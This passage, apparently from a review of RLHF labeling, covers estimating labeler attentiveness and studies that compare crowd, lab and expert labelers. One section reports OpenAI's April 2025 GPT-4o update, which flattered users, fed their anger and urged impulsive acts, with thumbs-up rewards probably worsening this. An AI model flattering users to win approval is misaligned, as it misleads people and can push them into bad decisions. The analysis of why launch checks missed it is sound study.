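1. The company generates one answer with a stronger model, A, and the other with a weaker model, B.
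2. Engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$, the share of pairs on which an attentive person would prefer A.
3. The company records how often each user picks A. The method assumes that this happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness. It is 0 for someone who clicks at random and 1 for someone who always judges carefully.
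4. An algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It combines this guess with each user's choices to estimate her $\eta$, uses the estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle.
5. The company trains only on labels from the users who seem most attentive, such as the top 80%.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user picks A in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%. Her estimated attentiveness is 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5, but with 50 comparisons the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1. Narrowing it to a margin of 0.1 either way would take about 1,600 comparisons. Knowing how other users behave helps, and so does a larger gap between the models. With $\mu$ at 0.98, 50 comparisons give a margin of about 0.25. However, Cai and Li warn that pairs with one very poor answer can be worse for training. If the models are equally good, careful and careless users both pick A half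 the time, so the method can't distinguish them.

Step 2 is needed because attentiveness can't be inferred from choices alone, just as reliability can't be in the Bradley–Terry model. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with $\mu = 1$.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each. A model trained on the top 80% of users beat its untrained version in 64% to 73% of comparisons, 1 to 6 percentage points more often than a model trained on all users. The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the test shows that the calculation works but gives little evidence about real users.

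The method penalizes unusual taste, as does weighting labelers by agreement with the majority. If every user gives the same number of labels, ranking them by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they pick A. A careful reader who prefers B's shorter answers half the time gets an estimate near zero, and the company discards her labels, but a user who always clicks on the longer answer passes if A's answers tend to be longer. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, which would help if the groups reflect real differences in taste.

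### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

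The training included several changes, one of which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

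Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behavior generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. But some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it.

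OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective impressions against favorable numbers. It launched the new version because of users' positive signals, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

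The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures in such tests, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. As with labelers who judge a model trained on their own preferences, a good result partly confirms that the training worked. The test also recorded immediate reactions, and OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A compliment may please a user at first and annoy her later, or lead her into a bad decision that the clicks don't capture.

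OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction.

### What one incident can establish

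The incident shows that a small group of experts can notice a problem even when user data are favorable, but not that experts are usually right when the two disagree. We know about this warning because the launch failed, but we don't know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose they call 80% of bad updates "slightly off" but also 40% of good ones, and one update in ten is bad. A warning then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to only 18%, and a company that blocked every such update would stop four or five good ones for each bad one. It would be better to respond to a warning by looking for a specific fault. Here, testing a few dozen conversations in which users propose terrible plans might have been enough to find it.

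The comparison also mixes up who judged with how they judged. The experts had long conversations with the model and compared it with OpenAI's written principles, while the users reacted to individual answers during everyday use. Users might have noticed the flattery too if they had spent an hour with the model and then described its personality, and the experts might have missed it if they had only clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. User feedback after the launch also helped OpenAI recognize the problem, so users were able to notice it.

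To learn whether to trust testers or the users in A/B tests, a company would have to record the testers' opinions and the A/B results before every launch, then compare both with what happened over the following months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so even a complete record from that period would have covered too few launches to give an answer.

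## The same task given to different groups of labelers

Giving different groups the same items and the same question is a better test of how much the choice of labelers matters than the disagreement between OpenAI's testers and its users over GPT-4o, because those two groups also did different things. A few researchers have come close to this, though in most of their studies the pay, the instructions or the number of labels also changed.

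### In the room and online

Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020), in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, ran one experiment with 24 people in a laboratory in Stockholm, 24 on Prolific and 24 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis (filed them in advance), but later changed their measure of agreement and dropped one of the four hypotheses.

Participants watched pairs of ten-second videos in which an animated character gestured while giving the same speech. They chose the video with the more human-like movements or said that the two were equal. After five practice trials, everyone judged 21 pairs. Fifteen compared gestures from two versions of a computer model. Four others contained a written or spoken instruction to report the video as broken. The remaining two pairs showed identical videos, so the right answer was "equal".

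The laboratory participants all used the same laptop, with a researcher in the room. The Prolific group closely matched them in age, gender and education. The Mechanical Turk workers were 13 years older on average, lived in the United States and were less likely to have a degree. Everyone received about $9.40 for roughly 20 minutes, as a cinema voucher in the laboratory and as money online.

The researchers expected the laboratory group to have different preferences, agree with each other more and pass more of the checks, but they found no significant difference on any of these. Of the 72 participants, 69 followed every instruction to report a broken video, and the three who missed one were all in the laboratory group. When shown identical videos, 32 people claimed at least once to see a difference, at similar rates in the three groups.

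The one difference was that people in the laboratory wrote longer comments at the end, which the researchers take as a possible sign of more effort. But they may also have felt awkward leaving the comment box empty with the experimenter nearby, and the labels themselves show no sign of greater care.

These results don't establish that the three settings are equivalent. Each group gave about 360 usable judgments. With the ρ of 0.2 assumed earlier, these carry only about as much information as 95 independent judgments, so a comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If one group really favored a version 10 points more often than another, the researchers would probably not have detected the difference. They report a statistical power of 0.95, calculated afterwards, but don't state what size of difference it refers to. For agreement, they relied on overlapping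 confidence intervals, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

Pay may also explain the result. The online workers earned the equivalent of $28 an hour. In an earlier study of the same gesture models, Mechanical Turk workers were paid $9 an hour, and 79% of participants dropped out or failed most of the attention checks. But the checks also differed between the studies. In the earlier one, the researchers asked participants to report any video too broken to judge, then spoiled the sound or picture of some clips without adding a message telling them to do so. The later study also admitted only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed 10,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%.

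The experiment is decent evidence that well-paid, experienced online workers can judge short videos about as attentively as people in a laboratory, but it is poor evidence of how well people work for $9 an hour. It also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how workers behave when they can use a chatbot.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, studied demonstrations instead of comparisons, with 87 people on Mechanical Turk and 17 students in person. Both groups taught a learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The in-person robot, like one version of the online learner, started with a strong bias toward putting every object in the closest bin. Each person taught the task twice, first with no sign of what the learner had learned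 and then with the learner indicating which bin it expected.

In both settings, seeing the learner's guess led people to give more outer-ring examples, and the biased learner then sorted better. In person, though, this happened with only nine of the 17 students. Online, a figure on the screen moved to the bin and announced its guess. The real robot showed its guess only by turning its head, and the other eight students thought it was watching the object or nodding. Practice probably doesn't explain the improvement, because those eight had the same practice and their robot did no better the second time.

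The researchers didn't explain the head movements because they wanted to know whether people would understand them unaided. This meant giving up one of the main advantages of working in person, which is that an experimenter in the room can normally clear up misunderstandings. The students were also younger than the online workers and earned about twice as much per hour. Showing the guess seems to help in both settings, but any difference between the two groups could come from the robot, the people or the pay.

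### Teaching workers the authors' standard

For *Uni-RLHF*, the crowdsourced robot labels mentioned earlier, Yuan and colleagues tested how far better instructions could bring remote workers toward the researchers' own judgments. They hired about 100 people with no experience of robotics research. For the test, experts labeled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left at an intersection, and five crowd labelers judged 100 clips each under three conditions:

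1. They read only a description of the task.
2. They also saw five worked examples with detailed explanations.
3. The researchers also discarded labels from workers who did badly on a small set of clips that experts had labeled.

Agreement with the experts rose at each step and ended at 98%. The experts who wrote the worked examples were the paper's authors, and they presumably labeled the 300 clips too. The 98% therefore measures how well the workers reproduced the authors' judgments. If the authors prefer a car that waits behind a slow vehicle to one that pulls around it, workers learn from the examples to prefer waiting. The filter then removes anyone who still disagrees, whether that is a taxi driver with a good reason or someone who wasn't watching.

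Filtering can also raise agreement without changing a single answer, just as deleting disputed pairs does. The gain from the worked examples is more interesting, because there the answers themselves changed. (If the same five people went through the conditions in order, some of that gain could be practice.)

If a project wants workers to apply the authors' judgment, it needs them to conform, and five examples are an easy way to achieve that. Whether the authors' standard leads to good driving is a separate question, and there is some evidence on it. A policy trained on crowd labels completed the left turn in 70% of attempts, compared with 53% for a policy trained on a reward function with eight hand-designed parts and 52% for one trained on synthetic labels. Training a policy on the labels from each of the three conditions would show whether the rise in agreement improved the driving.

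### Crowds against a known reward

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic labels with labels from a crowd large enough to remove most random error. The tasks were to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk and run. The researchers had 50 people judge each pair of clips and trained on the majority's choice. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgments.

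The first of the ten rounds gives the fairest comparison, because people and the program labeled the same pairs. In later rounds, each policy behaved differently and so produced different clips to label. A score of 1 in the table means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | After the first round: crowd / synthetic | After the last round: crowd / synthetic |
|---|---|---|
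| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to people's willingness to declare ties. At the start the robot mostly flails, and neither clip may show anything like walking. The program still picks the clip with the slightly higher reward, while people often call the two equal, which keeps the reward model from fitting a meaningless difference. This explanation is plausible, and letting the program declare a tie when two rewards are close would test it.

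The researchers explain the later deficit by saying that people can't tell which clip is better once both look like good walking. That fits badly with their finding that people agreed with each other more as training went on. Chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, which the researchers say suggests that the choices were getting easier.

Perhaps people had settled on a standard that differed from the reward. This fits the standing task best, where people came to agree with each other most, matched the program's labels least, and produced the policy that fell furthest behind. The researchers also scored every policy with the reward that had generated the synthetic labels, so a robot that stood in a way people liked could lose points for it. But the crowd's judgment wasn't flawless, since its "walk" was a run, with both feet off the ground at once. Asking new viewers to compare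 the final videos would help settle the question.

Selecting pairs by agreement didn't reliably help. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same when they dropped the workers who agreed with them least. Policies trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for policies trained on 100 random pairs. People agree most when the answer is obvious, so a reward model trained only on such pairs may learn little about close calls.

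Yuan and colleagues also compared crowd labels with synthetic ones, and their results show no general advantage for either. They report that crowd labels led to higher scores in all five Atari games they tried, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap was much smaller than the variation between training runs. It was large only in Breakout (33.5 points to 3.0) and Qbert (about 11,300 to 8,200). On simulated robots, synthetic labels gave slightly higher average scores with the most reliable of the three learning algorithms, by 0.4 to 4.1 points on a scale where an expert scores 100.

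In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) varied the number of labelers instead. A simulated robot arm had to open a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet in a kitchen, and labelers chose which of two images was closer to that goal. The robot learned better from 109 people who gave 2,678 labels than from four people who gave 1,670. The researchers conclude that a wider variety of feedback doesn't damage performance.

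The experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume, because the larger group gave 60% more labels. Its members also gave only about 25 labels each, compared with more than 400 for each of the four, so boredom may have affected the results. Using a random 1,670 of the larger group's labels would have removed the difference in volume without any new labeling. The 109 people were also not a typical crowd, since they were unpaid acquaintances of the research team and most had a degree.

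Torne and colleagues also designed their method to tolerate bad labels. It uses the labels only to choose where the robot explores next, and the robot then learns to repeat whatever it reached, so a wrong label wastes time but doesn't become part of the goal. This is a sensible way to use a crowd of unknown quality, but it makes the experiment a weak test of that quality, because the method withstands mistakes that ordinary RLHF would pass on to the policy.

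### Crowds and experts reading the same text

With text, researchers can check some labels against the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had AI models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Workers on Prolific marked errors in each text, such as repetition, contradictions and false statements. The researchers used a smaller set of labels from "experts" as an estimate of the truth.

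The workers missed factual errors, especially in the authoritative texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer in the cautious texts. Inattention doesn't explain this, because when the researchers planted answers to the wrong prompt in a related test, workers gave them the lower rating more than 97% of the time. The workers' chance-corrected agreement about factual errors was 0.64, so a project that relied on attention checks and agreement would have accepted their labels.

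The "experts" were the paper's three authors, who labeled 300 texts for each type of error. They put "experts" in quotation marks themselves and acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. They had predicted that a confident tone would mislead people, and they could tell from a text's tone whether it was meant to sound confident, even without seeing the hidden instruction. An author who expects errors in confident texts may search those texts harder. But outsiders can check these labels in a way they can't check a preference, because whether a statement in a how-to guide is false doesn't depend on who labels it.

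It is also unclear whether the authors did better because of what they knew or because they took longer. They are machine-learning researchers with no special knowledge of household products. Paying a second group of workers to look up every claim would show how much of the gap closes when workers spend more time on the task.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared crowd workers' labels with those of an independent expert. Six German speakers from Prolific labeled TikTok content for hate speech, and the expert then relabeled 120 items without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of these items, and on 96% of those where the workers were unanimous.

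Chance-corrected agreement was 0.65 between the expert and individual workers but only 0.47 among the workers. This is the pattern to expect if everyone applied the same standard and the workers made more random mistakes than the expert. If those mistakes were independent, the majority vote of three workers should have agreed with the expert at about 0.82. The actual figure was 0.73, so the workers may have shared some errors, but with 120 items the gap could be chance.

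In other tasks, the workers seem to apply a different standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a crowd and several AI models rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. The experts' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. They agreed well on whether a reply offered practical advice, but poorly on whether it showed an understanding of the other person's feelings.

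Crowdworkers' agreement with the experts on a question was only weakly correlated with the experts' agreement with each other (0.17). The correlation would have been higher if crowdworkers had been applying the experts' standard with less care. The AI models followed the experts' pattern much more closely, with a correlation of 0.67, and their median agreement with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' agreement with each other. That last comparison favors the models, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another expert but compared the model with the median of all three, which is steadier than any one person's rating.

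In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers labeled texts using a codebook, a set of written labeling rules. These crowdworkers, too, agreed with the original human coders less than language models did, even though the researchers had blocked copying and pasting and screened for bots. The crowd's labels were more divided on texts that had divided the coders, so some of the crowd's disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the texts.

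Identical instructions don't guarantee that people do the same task. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gave students and 30 Prolific workers the same introductory questionnaire before they labeled opinions about restaurants. Two of the workers marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention, such as the price, as neutral instead of leaving it blank. A majority vote would usually remove this mistake, but in a project with one label per item, the mistake would spoil all 200 sentences that each of them labeled.

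Crowd raters and experts can disagree about safety labels without either being wrong. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared labels from more than 100 crowd raters with gold labels from trust-and-safety specialists on 350 chatbot conversations. They point out that ideas of safety vary with people's identity, public opinion and how people interpret the law.

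### The same people, a different question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the people fixed and changed the question. They had 33 graduate students in a computer science course label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two students per pair. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5, and at a different time chose the better of the two or said that neither was better. (The paper also examines the "choice of annotators", but this means people against small AI models, not two groups of people.)

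Students agreed with each other about as often when they chose directly (59% of pairs) as when their choices were inferred from their ratings (54%). But a student's own ratings and direct choices agreed on only 60% of pairs. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 between a student's own ratings and choices and about 0.4 between students, so switching between rating and choosing changed the labels almost as much as switching students.

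Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats probably measure somewhat different things, and that very few pairs are ambiguous regardless of format. However, ordinary inconsistency could produce similar figures. No student answered the same question twice, so we don't know how often they would have repeated their own answers if the format had stayed the same. Either way, researchers who compare two groups should ask both the same question in the same format. If a laboratory group rates answers one at a time while a remote group compares them in pairs, the format alone could make the groups look different.

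### What each study held fixed

| Study | Labelers compared | Held fixed | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonell and colleagues | Laboratory, Prolific and Mechanical Turk | Videos, question, checks, value of the reward | Form of payment, and the age and country of the Mechanical Turk group |
| Huang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers and students in person | Sorting task and layout | How the learner showed its guess, pay, age |
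| Yuan and colleagues, left turn | Crowd labelers under three conditions | Driving task, experts' labels as the standard | Examples and filtering were the treatment; possibly practice |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Majority of 50 people and a program | Clips in the first round, learning method | Clips in later rounds, use of ties |
| Torne and colleagues | 109 acquaintances and four labelers | Kitchen task, labeling schedule | Total labels, labels per person |
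| Hosking and colleagues | Prolific workers and the authors | Texts and types of error | Care taken, knowledge of the hypothesis |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Prolific workers and one expert | Items and interface | Several votes against one |
| Kumar and colleagues | Experts, crowdworkers and AI models | Conversations and questions | Expertise, number of raters |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same students twice | People and answers | Question format was the treatment; also the occasion |

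None of these studies had authors, in-person participants and paid remote workers label the same clips and then trained a separate policy on each group's labels. Such an experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose labelers are right about 80% of the time and ρ is 0.05. With 34 people in each of the two larger groups and 50 labels from each person, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about 5 percentage points. That is narrow enough for the experiment to show that the groups are similarly accurate, if they are, rather than just fail to find a difference.

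The researchers would need to pay both groups the same and give them the same written instructions. A second remote group, paid less, would show how much of the result depends on pay. They would also need a measure of success that none of the labelers had defined, such as whether the car completes its turn, because scoring the policies by the authors' preferences would favor the authors' labels.
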